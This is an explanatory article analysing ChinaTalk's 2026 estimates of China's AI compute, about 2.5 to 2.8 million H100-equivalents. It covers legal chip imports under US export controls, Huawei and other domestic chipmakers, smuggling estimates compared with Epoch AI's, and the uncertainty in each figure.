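# ChinaTalk's estimate of China's AI compute: 2.5 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents

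## What did ChinaTalk estimate, and in what unit?

China's AI compute is the computing power that Chinese companies and public bodies can use to build and run artificial-intelligence models. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, published two estimates of it on consecutive days in April 2026, both titled *How Much Compute Does China Have?* In the first, Aqib Zakaria counted chips and arrived at the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s. The H100 is the Nvidia processor that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. In the second, subtitled "A Demand-Side Analysis", Nick Corvino added up the work that Chinese AI systems do, inferred how many chips that work requires, and also reached about 2.8 million. The articles apparently appeared on 7 and 8 April, since a reader's comment on the second treats 8 April as its date.

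AI models run on specialised processors that do huge numbers of multiplications and additions at once. Developers need these chips to train models and to run them. During training, a large group of chips works through a body of data, often for weeks or months, and adjusts the model's internal numbers. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference, and it continues for as long as anyone uses the model. A country's stock of chips therefore limits both the models its companies can train and the number of users they can serve.

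The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. China now gets part of its supply through smuggling and rented data centres abroad, where neither buyers nor sellers publish figures, so there is no public count of its AI compute. Even Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the world's AI chips, leaves rented computing power out of its figures for China and estimates smuggling separately.

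### The two calculations and their totals

Zakaria makes a supply-side estimate by estimating how many chips each route to computing power has supplied to Chinese users, converting them into a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), and adding up the results. Some of the inputs come from company filings and sales data, others from press reports, tender documents and informed guesses. Corvino makes a demand-side estimate by working out how many chips would have to be running to support chatbots, business software, video feeds, surveillance and the training of new models, then scaling that number up to account for idle chips.

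Zakaria and Corvino both say they worked separately. Zakaria writes that they compared notes only after finishing, and Corvino writes that neither had shared a number before then. Corvino adds that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

The supply-side total has four parts. For each, the table gives Zakaria's central estimate and the range that Zakaria considers 90% likely to contain the true value.

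| Route | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Where the chips are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | about 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | China |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | China |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | China |
| Remote access | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | Abroad |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

Remote access means Chinese companies using chips in data centres outside China, usually by renting them. It is the largest of the four parts, at 36% of the total. The other three add up to about 1.8 million H100e, which is the estimate of computing power located in China. The headline figure of 2.8 million includes remote access, so it measures how much computing power China can use.

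The total describes China's compute at roughly the end of 2025. The smuggling estimate covers 2024 and 2025, though some of the shipment figures for smaller Chinese chipmakers stop in mid-2025. Zakaria left out Nvidia and AMD orders that were still awaiting approval and did not subtract chips that have burnt out.

For scale, Zakaria cites an Epoch AI estimate that the leading chip designers have sold a total of 20 million H100e. China's share would then be about a seventh (14%), slightly more than the "about an eighth" in Zakaria's text. The comparison is a little uneven because Zakaria's count includes roughly 200,000 H100e from smaller Chinese designers, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database concentrates on Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei.

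ChinaTalk's published totals differ slightly. Zakaria's headline figure is 2.8 million, and the four parts sum to 2.84 million. Corvino, writing a day later, credited Zakaria with about 2.7 million. A later ChinaTalk article, *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, gave the joint result as roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million. It did not explain the lower end, and neither calculation has 2.5 million as its central figure. The 2.7 million may come from an earlier draft, because Zakaria raised one input by 72,000 H100e after late news of a large smuggling case, and the total would otherwise have been 2.77 million. This is only a guess, and the differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the count. The arithmetic in the supply-side article supports 2.8 million.

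### The H100-equivalent

AI chips differ so much in speed that a bare count of them means little. Zakaria followed Epoch AI in converting every chip into H100-equivalents, using its peak speed on 8-bit numbers, which are numbers that a chip stores in eight binary digits:

$$\text{H100e} = N \times \frac{P_{\text{chip}}}{P_{\text{H100}}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of chips of a given type, $P_{\text{chip}}$ is the peak number of 8-bit operations one such chip can perform per second, and $P_{\text{H100}}$ is the same figure for an H100. A million chips with 2.3 times the H100's peak count as 2.3 million H100e.

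The peak must be the "dense" figure, which assumes that the chip carries out every multiplication. Nvidia's chips can also skip some multiplications by zero, a technique called sparsity, and the larger numbers on specification sheets often assume it. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100*, a university computing service's page on the chip, gives 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity and half that without, so the reference value is 1,979 trillion. Dividing a chip's sparse figure by the H100's dense one would give the chip twice its proper value.

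Nvidia's H20 shows how far the conversion can shrink a large number of chips. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describes it as a downgraded chip that Nvidia designed to stay within the export limits. Nvidia shipped it from February 2024 until the US government banned its export to China in April 2025, according to Epoch AI. Its dense 8-bit peak is about 296 trillion operations per second, so

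$$\frac{296}{1{,}979} \approx 0.15$$

Zakaria estimates that China bought 1,495,352 H20s, which comes to 223,658 H100e. No other type of chip in the count is as numerous, yet the H20 supplies only about 8% of the total. (The false precision of such figures is deliberate. Epoch AI, from whose data they come, often leaves its estimates unrounded because sums of unrounded numbers are slightly more accurate, and warns against reading them as exact.)

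Huawei's Ascend 910C, a leading Chinese chip, is harder to convert because it has no published 8-bit rating. In *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, which sets out Epoch AI's methods, You, Somala and Edelman (2025) assumed that the chip works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, as its predecessor, the 910B, does. They estimated an 8-bit peak of about 1,500 to 1,600 trillion operations per second, or 0.76 to 0.81 of an H100, from a 16-bit rating of 780 to 800 trillion. Zakaria counts 650,000 of the chips as 498,971 H100e, a ratio of 0.77, which is within that range. On this measure, the 910Cs supply more than twice as much computing power as all the H20s, with fewer than half as many chips.

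The 910C's contribution varies by only about 33,000 H100e across the band. The assumption that the chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones matters much more. If it were no faster, each chip would count for about 0.4 H100e, and China's total would fall by around 240,000 H100e.

Epoch AI chose 8-bit numbers because developers now use them widely for inference and, at the major labs, for training. Another number format would usually give similar ratios, since a chip's peak speed tends to double when the numbers are half as long. Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy because it compares specifications on paper and ignores factors such as memory and networking. Zakaria considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 at inference, even though it counts as only 0.15 H100-equivalents.

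### How wide the uncertainty is

A 90% interval is a range that the estimator believes has a 90% chance of containing the true value. It depends on the estimator's judgement of the evidence, so an estimator who overlooks a whole supply channel can give a narrow interval that misses the true value.

Zakaria derived the intervals for smuggling in 2025 and for remote access from Monte Carlo simulations, in which a computer repeats a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs. You and colleagues use the same technique to estimate how many AI chips AMD has sold. In each round, the computer draws a figure for AMD's revenue from a chip and a price from the range that analysts and the press report ($10,000 to $15,000 for one model), then divides the revenue by the price. The median, or middle result, becomes the central estimate, and the spread of results provides the interval. Zakaria's smuggling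 simulation ran 200,000 rounds. Running many rounds shows how the uncertainties combine, but it cannot correct a wrong input range.

Zakaria's interval for the whole count, 1.8 to 4.8 million, matches the sums of the four low ends (1.75 million) and the four high ends (4.8 million). If the four errors are independent, this is wider than a 90% interval needs to be, because all four estimates would have to be far off in the same direction for the total to reach either end. Treating the errors as independent gives roughly 2.2 to 4 million. They may not be independent, though, because a chip that smugglers diverted to China from a data centre in Southeast Asia could be counted as both smuggled and remote.

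Zakaria describes the result as "one that we are confident is correct within an order of magnitude", and would be shocked if it were much more accurate than that. Read literally, this remark allows for a factor of ten either way, or anything from 280,000 to 28 million H100e. That range is oddly wide given the 90% interval, whose ends are both within a factor of two of the central figure.

The literal reading allows a wider range than the evidence does. Zakaria trusts the figures for legal imports and Chinese-made chips most, and their low ends alone add up to 955,000 H100e, without counting smuggled or rented chips. The upper extreme, 28 million, would exceed the 20 million that Epoch AI attributes to the leading chip designers worldwide. Corvino, whose method involves more guesswork, gives a range of 1.9 to 5.6 million. A true figure of 2 million or 4 million would not be very surprising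 under either calculation, so differences of a few hundred thousand between published totals mean little.

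## How many AI chips has China bought legally or made itself?

Legal imports and Chinese-made chips make up almost half of the supply-side total, about 1.37 million of 2.84 million H100e. The evidence for this half is better than for the rest, since listed companies sell most of these chips and publish their revenue. Zakaria relied on Epoch AI's data for the Nvidia and Huawei chips. The Nvidia counts agree well with other evidence. Huawei supplies more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made computing power, but its counts are less certain because outside estimates of its 2025 output differ by a factor of four.

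### Legal imports and the US export rules

Nvidia began shipping the A100, then its best data-centre chip, in June 2020 and could sell it freely in China for more than two years. In October 2022 the US government barred exports to China of the A100 and any AI chip that matched it. According to ChinaTalk, the rule applied to chips that combined high arithmetic performance with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia therefore made the A800 and H800 for China, which had roughly the same arithmetic performance as the A100 and H100 but slower connections. Chinese companies could buy them for about a year.

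In October 2023 the US government closed this gap with much stricter limits on arithmetic performance itself. According to the Institute for Progress, the H100 exceeds the current limit almost tenfold. Nvidia responded to the new limits with the H20, which has very fast memory that makes it well suited to inference. AMD responded with a comparable chip, the MI308X. The US government stopped exports of both chips in April 2025.

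Later that year the Trump administration said it would allow H20 sales again, but the Chinese government blocked imports, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. On 8 December 2025 the administration announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with better memory. Nvidia had not shipped any by the end of January 2026, according to Epoch AI.

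| Chip | Period of legal sale | Chips | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 197,789 | 0.32 | 62,363 |
| AMD MI250X | to October 2022 | about 3,000 | 0.19 | 582 |
| Nvidia A800 | late 2022 to October 2023 | 121,077 | 0.32 | 38,175 |
| Nvidia H800 | late 2022 to October 2023 | 116,423 | 1.00 | 116,423 |
| Nvidia H20 | February 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,352 | 0.15 | 223,658 |
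| AMD MI308X | to 2025 | 32,500 | 0.66 | 21,523 |
| Total | | about 1.97 million | | 462,724 |

The 2023 rule made legal computing power much more expensive. At the typical prices Epoch AI uses, $30,000 for an H800 and $12,000 for an H20, Chinese buyers paid about $30,000 per H100e for H800s and about $80,000 per H100e for H20s. They still bought about 1.5 million H20s, which suggests that they valued the chip's memory.

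Nvidia does not publish unit sales for each chip, so Epoch AI estimates them from revenue and prices, as it does for AMD. For example, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in spring 2025. At an average price of about $11,400, that is roughly 400,000 chips. Epoch AI's quarterly figures from January 2026 add up exactly to the A800, H800 and H20 counts in the table. They include 963,000 H20s for 2024, close to the roughly one million that analysts quoted by Reuters had estimated. The evidence for the A800 and H800 is less direct. Nvidia never reported revenue from either chip, so Epoch AI inferred the numbers from Chinese customers' spending, which was about 19% of Nvidia's data-centre sales at the time.

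The A100 count is the weakest of the Nvidia figures, and it accounts for most of the uncertainty in Zakaria's range of 395,000 to 570,000 H100e. Nvidia sold the same A100 worldwide, and Epoch AI estimates only that Chinese customers bought 10% to 20% of them before the controls. Epoch AI's sales data also start in 2022. Nvidia sold roughly 589,000 A100s in the first three quarters of that year, so China's share would be 59,000 to 118,000. At least about 80,000 of the 197,789 in the table would have to date from 2020 and 2021.

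That is plausible and would explain a small discrepancy. Epoch AI's median estimate of official Nvidia sales to China since 2022 is 400,000 H100e, while the Nvidia rows in the table add up to 441,000. The difference equals about 130,000 A100s. Subtracting those would leave China with about 12% of the A100s sold in early 2022, which is within Epoch AI's range.

The estimate of 21,500 H100e for AMD's MI308X looks too high, though it hardly affects the total. AMD disclosed $390 million of MI308X sales to China in 2025, and Epoch AI divided this by a price of $12,000 to get 32,500 chips. At 0.66 H100e, each chip would have more than four times the arithmetic performance of an H20, even though AMD designed it to meet the same export rule. If the chips were only as fast as the H20, they would add about 5,000 H100e.

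Zakaria left out Google's and Amazon's AI chips, which those companies keep mostly for their own data centres, and Intel's Gaudi chips, which have no confirmed Chinese buyers. Epoch AI does not track Nvidia's gaming chips, some of which can do small-scale AI work. The pending H200 orders are a much bigger omission for anyone using the estimate after 2025. Each H200 counts as one H100e, so deliveries of about 460,000 would double the legal total.

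### Chinese-made chips

Huawei is by far the largest Chinese maker of AI chips. The next largest, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, supplies only 8% of the Chinese-made total.

| Maker | Chips | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei (Ascend 910C) | 650,000 | 0.77 | 498,971 |
| Huawei (Ascend 910B) | 600,000 | 0.34 | 201,798 |
| Alibaba (T-Head) | 470,000 | 0.15 | 70,500 |
| Cambricon | 170,000 | 0.26 | 44,030 |
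| Hygon | 160,000 | 0.17 | 26,560 |
| Baidu (Kunlunxin) | 200,000 | 0.13 | 25,800 |
| Enflame | 80,000 | 0.19 | 15,000 |
| Iluvatar | 53,000 | 0.18 | 9,600 |
| MetaX | 25,000 | 0.24 | 6,075 |
| Moore Threads | 25,000 | 0.15 | 3,750 |
| Biren | 12,000 | 0.19 | 2,304 |
| Total | about 2.4 million | | 904,388 |

The counts cover different periods. Huawei's runs from the start of 2024, when Epoch AI's data for the company begins, to the end of 2025. Iluvatar's stops on 30 June 2025, and Moore Threads' and Enflame's stop at about the same time. The table therefore omits half a year of sales by some small makers and all the Ascend chips Huawei made before 2024. Those chips include the original Ascend 910, whose fastest version was roughly comparable to the A100, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Epoch AI thinks the vast majority of Huawei's AI chips are less than two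 years old, so the missing ones probably add little. Zakaria also left out two very small makers, Tsingmicro and Sunrise, for lack of specifications and reliable order numbers.

Among the smaller makers, Epoch AI has since checked only Cambricon's count against a company filing. According to its 2025 annual report, Cambricon produced 127,673 chips that year, up 409.84%, which implies about 25,000 in 2024. It sold 117,436 chips in 2025. Epoch AI excluded about 7,200 small chips meant for devices outside data centres, leaving roughly 135,000 data-centre chips over the two years, or 35,000 H100e. Zakaria's count of 170,000 may include models from before 2024. If it does not, it is about 9,000 H100e too high, or 1% of the Chinese-made total.

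T-Head's 470,000 chips matter more, but no comparable check exists for them. Zakaria expected some of the Chinese makers to go public soon and reveal more about their shipments in their prospectuses.

The Huawei figures are estimates by outside analysts, which Epoch AI compared and combined. For 2024 most of the analysts agreed on 400,000 to 450,000 910Bs, although the Financial Times reported only 200,000. They disagreed much more about 2025:

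- The US Commerce Department put Huawei's output for the year at 200,000 Ascend chips.
- People familiar with Huawei's plans spoke of 300,000 to 400,000, according to McGuire.
- An analyst at Mizuho Securities forecast 700,000, as reported in TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025).
- The brokerage Bernstein also estimated 700,000, half of them 910Bs and half 910Cs.
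- The research firm SemiAnalysis arrived at 805,000, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. The figure comes from Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

Epoch AI chose figures close to SemiAnalysis's, 200,000 910Bs and 600,000 910Cs, because SemiAnalysis had published far more detail than the others. McGuire cites SemiAnalysis for a much lower number, 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. But the September 2025 article gives a figure of that size as the forecast for 2026, when Huawei would have to rely on Chinese-made memory.

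The choice between these estimates affects the total more than all the smaller makers put together. If Huawei made only 200,000 chips in 2025, and all were 910Cs, the Chinese-made total would fall by about 370,000 H100e, to about 530,000, just below the bottom of Zakaria's interval (560,000 to 1.1 million). Bernstein's even split would lower the total by about 140,000. Epoch AI suspects that the Commerce Department counted only chips made entirely within China, which would make the department's low figure compatible with the higher ones.

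### Foreign parts, real performance and failed chips

Many of Huawei's chips contain foreign parts. Epoch AI reports that a teardown of a 910C found logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, from Taiwan's TSMC. The chip's memory came from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of US export controls, according to Patel and colleagues.

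A 910B needs one of these dies and a 910C needs two, so the 1.25 million Huawei chips in the count contain 1.9 million. Even if a fifth of the dies were lost in assembly, 2.4 million would have been enough, so TSMC could have made the dies for every Huawei chip in the table. McGuire thinks TSMC may have made all or nearly all of them, while Patel and colleagues believe that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, made some. China has the same computing power wherever the dies were made, but their origin makes the 904,000 H100e a poor guide to how much Chinese factories could produce without foreign parts.

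The conversion into H100e is also uncertain. Published ratings for the 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second, depending on the version, so the 600,000 chips would be equivalent to between 170,000 and 243,000 H100e. Because the 910C has no published 8-bit rating, Epoch AI has since compared it with the H100 on 16-bit operations, for which both chips have published figures. In that 2026 work on Huawei, Epoch AI put the 910C at about 0.8 H100e, slightly more than Zakaria's 0.77.

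The 910C's actual performance seems to be lower. Researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found that it performs about 60% as well as an H100, according to McGuire, and Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. At 0.6 H100e each, the 910Cs would supply 390,000 H100e, about 109,000 less than in the table. The 910C may fall further short in training, where it has given Chinese developers particular trouble.

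Like Zakaria, Epoch AI does not subtract failed chips. It estimates that an AI chip typically lasts three to six years. If all the A100s, the oldest chips in the count, had stopped working, the count of legal imports would fall by 13% and the overall total by about 2%. Most of the other chips date from 2024 or 2025, so failures should not have reduced the stock much yet. Unsold or uninstalled chips could make a bigger difference, because Epoch AI assumes that Huawei sold everything it made and counts chips when they are delivered, which can be months before a data centre uses them.

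### Why memory limits Huawei's output

A logic die is useful only if data reach it fast enough. Most AI chips therefore use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies. The stacks sit beside the logic die, and thousands of tiny wires connect them to it. A 910C has eight 16-gigabyte stacks, for a total of 128 gigabytes.

China could make very little HBM itself in 2024 and 2025, so Huawei depended on a stockpile. On 2 December 2024 the US government announced export controls on HBM and gave companies until the end of the month to comply. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between the announcement and the deadline, according to Patel and colleagues. They put China's total purchases at 13 million stacks, which is enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

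Patel and colleagues were much more optimistic about logic dies. They expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. They also expected its capacity for advanced chips to grow from 45,000 wafers (the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut dies) a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC used all of that capacity for Huawei's AI chips, it could produce tens of millions of dies a year. They calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory. But they expected CXMT, China's main memory manufacturer, to produce only about 2 million HBM stacks that year, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips.

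Epoch AI revisited the question in a September 2026 report on Huawei's plans. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) summarises the findings. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. It based this estimate on how many chips each source of memory could support.

To estimate the stockpile, Epoch AI assumed that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million stacks, or about 166 million gigabytes of memory. Production in late 2024 and 2025 would have used roughly 122 million gigabytes, including losses in assembly. The remaining 44 million or so would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI then added 150,000 chips because it believes Huawei used some smuggled memory in 2025 and so saved part of the stockpile. It calls this estimate of smuggled memory highly speculative.

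The rest of the 2026 output is a new chip, the Ascend 950, in two versions. The 950DT uses HBM, and the 950PR uses slower but more plentiful memory. The last column below applies Epoch AI's conversion factors to its unit counts.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | remaining foreign HBM | 430,000 | about 340,000 |
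| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | about 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100e in 2026, so Huawei's 880,000 would be less than 4% of Nvidia's output, and at most 6% within Epoch AI's intervals. Huawei's output for that one year would still nearly equal the total Zakaria counted from all Chinese makers up to the end of 2025.

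Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is close to the 250,000 to 300,000 that Patel and colleagues forecast at SemiAnalysis. But they did not expect the 950PR. They had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale inference, but Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage of inference in which a model reads a user's request, which depends less on memory speed. Huawei's target for 2026 is about 750,000 of these chips, and even that will probably fall short of demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

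Logic dies also seem harder for China to make than Patel and colleagues suggested. The Mizuho analyst estimated in May 2025 that only about 30% of 910Cs were usable. For the Ascend 950, Huawei then shrank each of the chip's two logic dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller ones because it now relies much more on SMIC. The 950 has only about half the 8-bit performance of an H100, which is less than the 910C has. Memory may still limit production more than logic dies do in 2026, but even with abundant memory, Huawei probably could not have made 5 million chips as powerful as the 910C.

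Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese HBM, its output could reach about 1 million H100e in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's. An implausibly large smuggling operation that supplied ten times as much HBM as Huawei's domestic suppliers would raise that share to about 11%.

As China makes more HBM, the weakness of Huawei's chips will matter more. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's advantage in usable memory over Huawei's domestic supply will shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte will grow from about 3 times to 9 times. TSMC can fit about twice as many transistors into a given area as SMIC, which cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines because of export controls. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking layers of logic, but the first Ascend chip built this way is due in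 2030, about two years after Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030 on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

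## How much smuggled computing power is in the total?

Smuggled chips make up 452,000 H100e of ChinaTalk's count, about a quarter of the computing power inside China. There are no sales figures for these chips, so researchers extrapolate from the cases that journalists and prosecutors have found. One method is to add up the chips that have gone missing from legitimate sales channels and divide by the share of smuggling that is detected. Another is to multiply the number of dealers selling banned chips in China by the number of chips each one sells. Both methods depend heavily on quantities that nobody has measured.

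### The CNAS estimate for 2024

ChinaTalk's figure for 2024 comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank. Its median estimate is that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China that year, with a 90% interval that ChinaTalk reports as about 17,500 to 780,000.

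The interval is so wide because the model multiplies uncertain numbers. A later study by Epoch AI reused two of the inputs: between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The middle of each range, measured in ratios, is about 75 dealers and 1,560 chips, which gives

$$75 \times 1{,}560 \approx 117{,}000 \text{ chips}$$

Using the two low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and using the two high ends gives 1.8 million. This is only a rough reconstruction, because Grunewald and Fist also modelled a second route and combined it with the first, but it comes close to their median.

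Grunewald and Fist had some evidence that does not depend on the model. They found 57 listings for servers with banned chips and 75 for individual chips on three Chinese websites. Among listings that stated the seller's stock, the average was about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for individual chips. If the other sellers had similar stocks, the total would be about 98,000 chips. Grunewald and Fist warn that some listings were probably fake and that sellers would not advertise the largest deals. They also cite the founder of a Chinese start-up, who estimated in 2024 that China had more than 100,000 H100s.

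Their evidence of demand is less useful for estimating how much computing power was smuggled. Of 22 notable AI models developed exclusively in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips. This shows that developers preferred American chips, but they could have used ones bought legally before export rules tightened.

Grunewald and Fist write that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Their interval includes much lower numbers, so the phrase they use elsewhere, "more likely than not", is more accurate. Their median estimate for 2024 has also risen elevenfold since October 2023, when they put it at 12,500 chips, assuming a concerted smuggling effort. The increase came partly from new press reports of large deals.

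### ChinaTalk's simulation for 2025

For 2025, Zakaria ran a Monte Carlo simulation similar to the CNAS one. It accounted for two changes that probably increased smuggling. The US ban on the H20 in April gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy on the black market, and Nvidia was now shipping large numbers of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. The B200, a Blackwell chip, counts as about 2.5 H100e. Zakaria also used a Financial Times report that smugglers had brought at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China in about three months. The median estimate was 312,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 176,000 to 565,000.

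Before March 2026 the median had been 240,000 H100e. That month, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the American server maker Supermicro over at least $2.5 billion of AI servers that allegedly went to China (Choudhury 2026, *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*). In response, Zakaria raised the simulation's lower bound on smuggling, which increased the median by 72,000 H100e, or 30%.

A single indictment should not have moved the median so far if the simulation had already allowed enough for large undiscovered schemes. Known cases set a minimum in this model, so a new case can raise the estimate, but a year without new cases would not lower it. If further revisions are likely to be upward, the current figure is probably too low.

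The interval for 2025 also looks too narrow. Its upper bound is only 3.2 times its lower bound, compared with 45 times for 2024, even though Epoch AI found less reporting on the number of dealers in 2025.

ChinaTalk got its total by adding the 2024 and 2025 medians, counting the 140,000 chips from 2024 as 140,000 H100e. It added the two low ends and the two high ends to get the range. More than half of the upper limit of 1,345,000 therefore comes from the CNAS estimate for 2024, even though ChinaTalk thinks smugglers moved more computing power in 2025.

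### Epoch AI's two estimates

Three weeks after ChinaTalk's articles, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used the evidence more systematically and arrived at a higher figure. Epoch AI first listed the cases from 2024 and 2025 in which chips had allegedly gone to China or could not be found.

| Case | Chips | Share that are B200s | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | about 80,000 | 50% | about 141,000 |
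| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 80% | about 111,000 |
| Aperia | about 10,000 | none | about 10,000 |
| Nine smaller cases | about 19,000 | none | about 18,000 |
| Total, as published | about 157,000 | | about 282,000 |

Supermicro and Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore, account for nearly 90% of the estimated smuggled computing power. It is uncertain in both cases how many of the chips reached China. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case explicitly traced only $510 million of servers to China, or about 29,000 H100-equivalents at the average price in that case, but they alleged that most of the servers went there. Epoch AI therefore assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers in the case reached China. For Megaspeed, where the evidence came from press reports, it assumed between zero and 50,000 chips did.

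Epoch AI then adjusted the list for false or exaggerated allegations and for smuggling that nobody had detected. In simplified form, the calculation is

$$\text{smuggled} = \frac{\text{chips alleged} \times \text{share that reached China} \times \text{accuracy of reports}}{\text{share of smuggling detected}}$$

Taking the middle of the range for Supermicro and Megaspeed and all of the smaller cases leaves about 190,000 H100e. Epoch AI's median for the accuracy of reports is 80%, and its median detection rate is 25%. The result is

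$$\frac{190{,}000 \times 0.8}{0.25} \approx 610{,}000 \text{ H100e}$$

Epoch AI's full simulation gave a somewhat lower median of 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The detection rate alone can account for nearly all of that spread. In the simplified calculation, a rate of 10% gives about 1.5 million H100e and a rate of 80% gives 190,000. Epoch AI's main text uses this 10% to 80% range for the detection rate, although a technical note to the same study gives 10% to 60%.

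No data on chip smuggling support the 25% detection rate. Epoch AI based it partly on estimates that about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud are detected. It expects chip smuggling to be detected more often than some other kinds of smuggling, because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover earlier shipments. The true rate could be even higher when measured in chips, since very large schemes are harder to hide than small ones, and two large schemes dominate the list.

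The second estimate starts from the black market in China. Like Grunewald and Fist, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by sales per dealer. It widened the range for 2025 to between 20 and 200 dealers and allowed for much larger sales while the H20 ban was in force, because the Financial Times had reported that one dealer sold almost $400 million of chips in that period. Epoch AI then scaled up the result, assuming that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers and that buyers import the rest themselves. This gave a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

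Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate sales channel and reach a buyer in China, so the two methods should give the same answer. Their medians are fairly close given the width of the intervals. But the methods are not fully independent, because five small cases appear in the evidence for both, and some of the chips the Financial Times found on sale may have come from the Supermicro scheme.

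Epoch AI combined the estimates by averaging random draws from each, giving more weight to the one based on missing chips. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Despite the weighting, this median is closer to 700,000 than to 530,000 because both distributions have a long upper tail, so a very high draw from either one raises the average.

Averaging also narrowed the interval, since the two estimates seldom both draw very high or very low values at once. The lower end, 290,000 H100e, is now above the 282,000 in the list of cases, which includes chips that may never have reached China. The estimate based on missing chips has a lower end of 180,000, which seems a safer minimum. Epoch AI considers it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000, but its evidence does not quite support that much confidence.

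### Why Epoch AI's total is higher

Epoch AI's median is 46% higher than ChinaTalk's. Its comparison of the estimates, with the ratio of H100e to chips added in the last column, shows why:

| Year | Estimate | Chips | H100e | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Grunewald and Fist | 136,000 | 103,000 | 0.76 |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 0.94 |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 | 312,000 | 1.44 |
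| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 | 480,000 | 1.71 |

For 2024, ChinaTalk assumed that nearly all the smuggled chips were H100s or H200s, which count as one H100e each. But in the CNAS model only about two-thirds were, and the rest were A100s, worth 0.32 H100e each. Epoch AI therefore converted the CNAS estimate into about 103,000 H100e, which would make the sum of the two medians 415,000 H100e instead of 452,000. Epoch AI's own estimate for 2024 is still higher than ChinaTalk's 140,000 H100e, because Epoch AI assumed more chips and a smaller share of A100s.

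Most of the gap comes from 2025. Epoch AI emphasises the types of chip, and assumed that about half of those smuggled that year were Blackwells. ChinaTalk's ratio of 1.44 implies about 30% if the rest were H100s or H200s. The evidence favours a large Blackwell share. The Financial Times described the B200 as the most sought-after chip on the Chinese black market, and B200s make up much of the hardware in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases.

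The number of chips matters at least as much as the ratio. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 would have been about 58,000 H100e higher if it had kept its count of 216,000 chips but used Epoch AI's ratio. It would have been about 92,000 H100e higher with Epoch AI's count of 280,000 chips and ChinaTalk's ratio.

Chip counts and H100-equivalents (H100e) are easy to confuse. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of over 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025. That fits Epoch AI's total of 466,000 chips, but it is also almost exactly ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 H100e.

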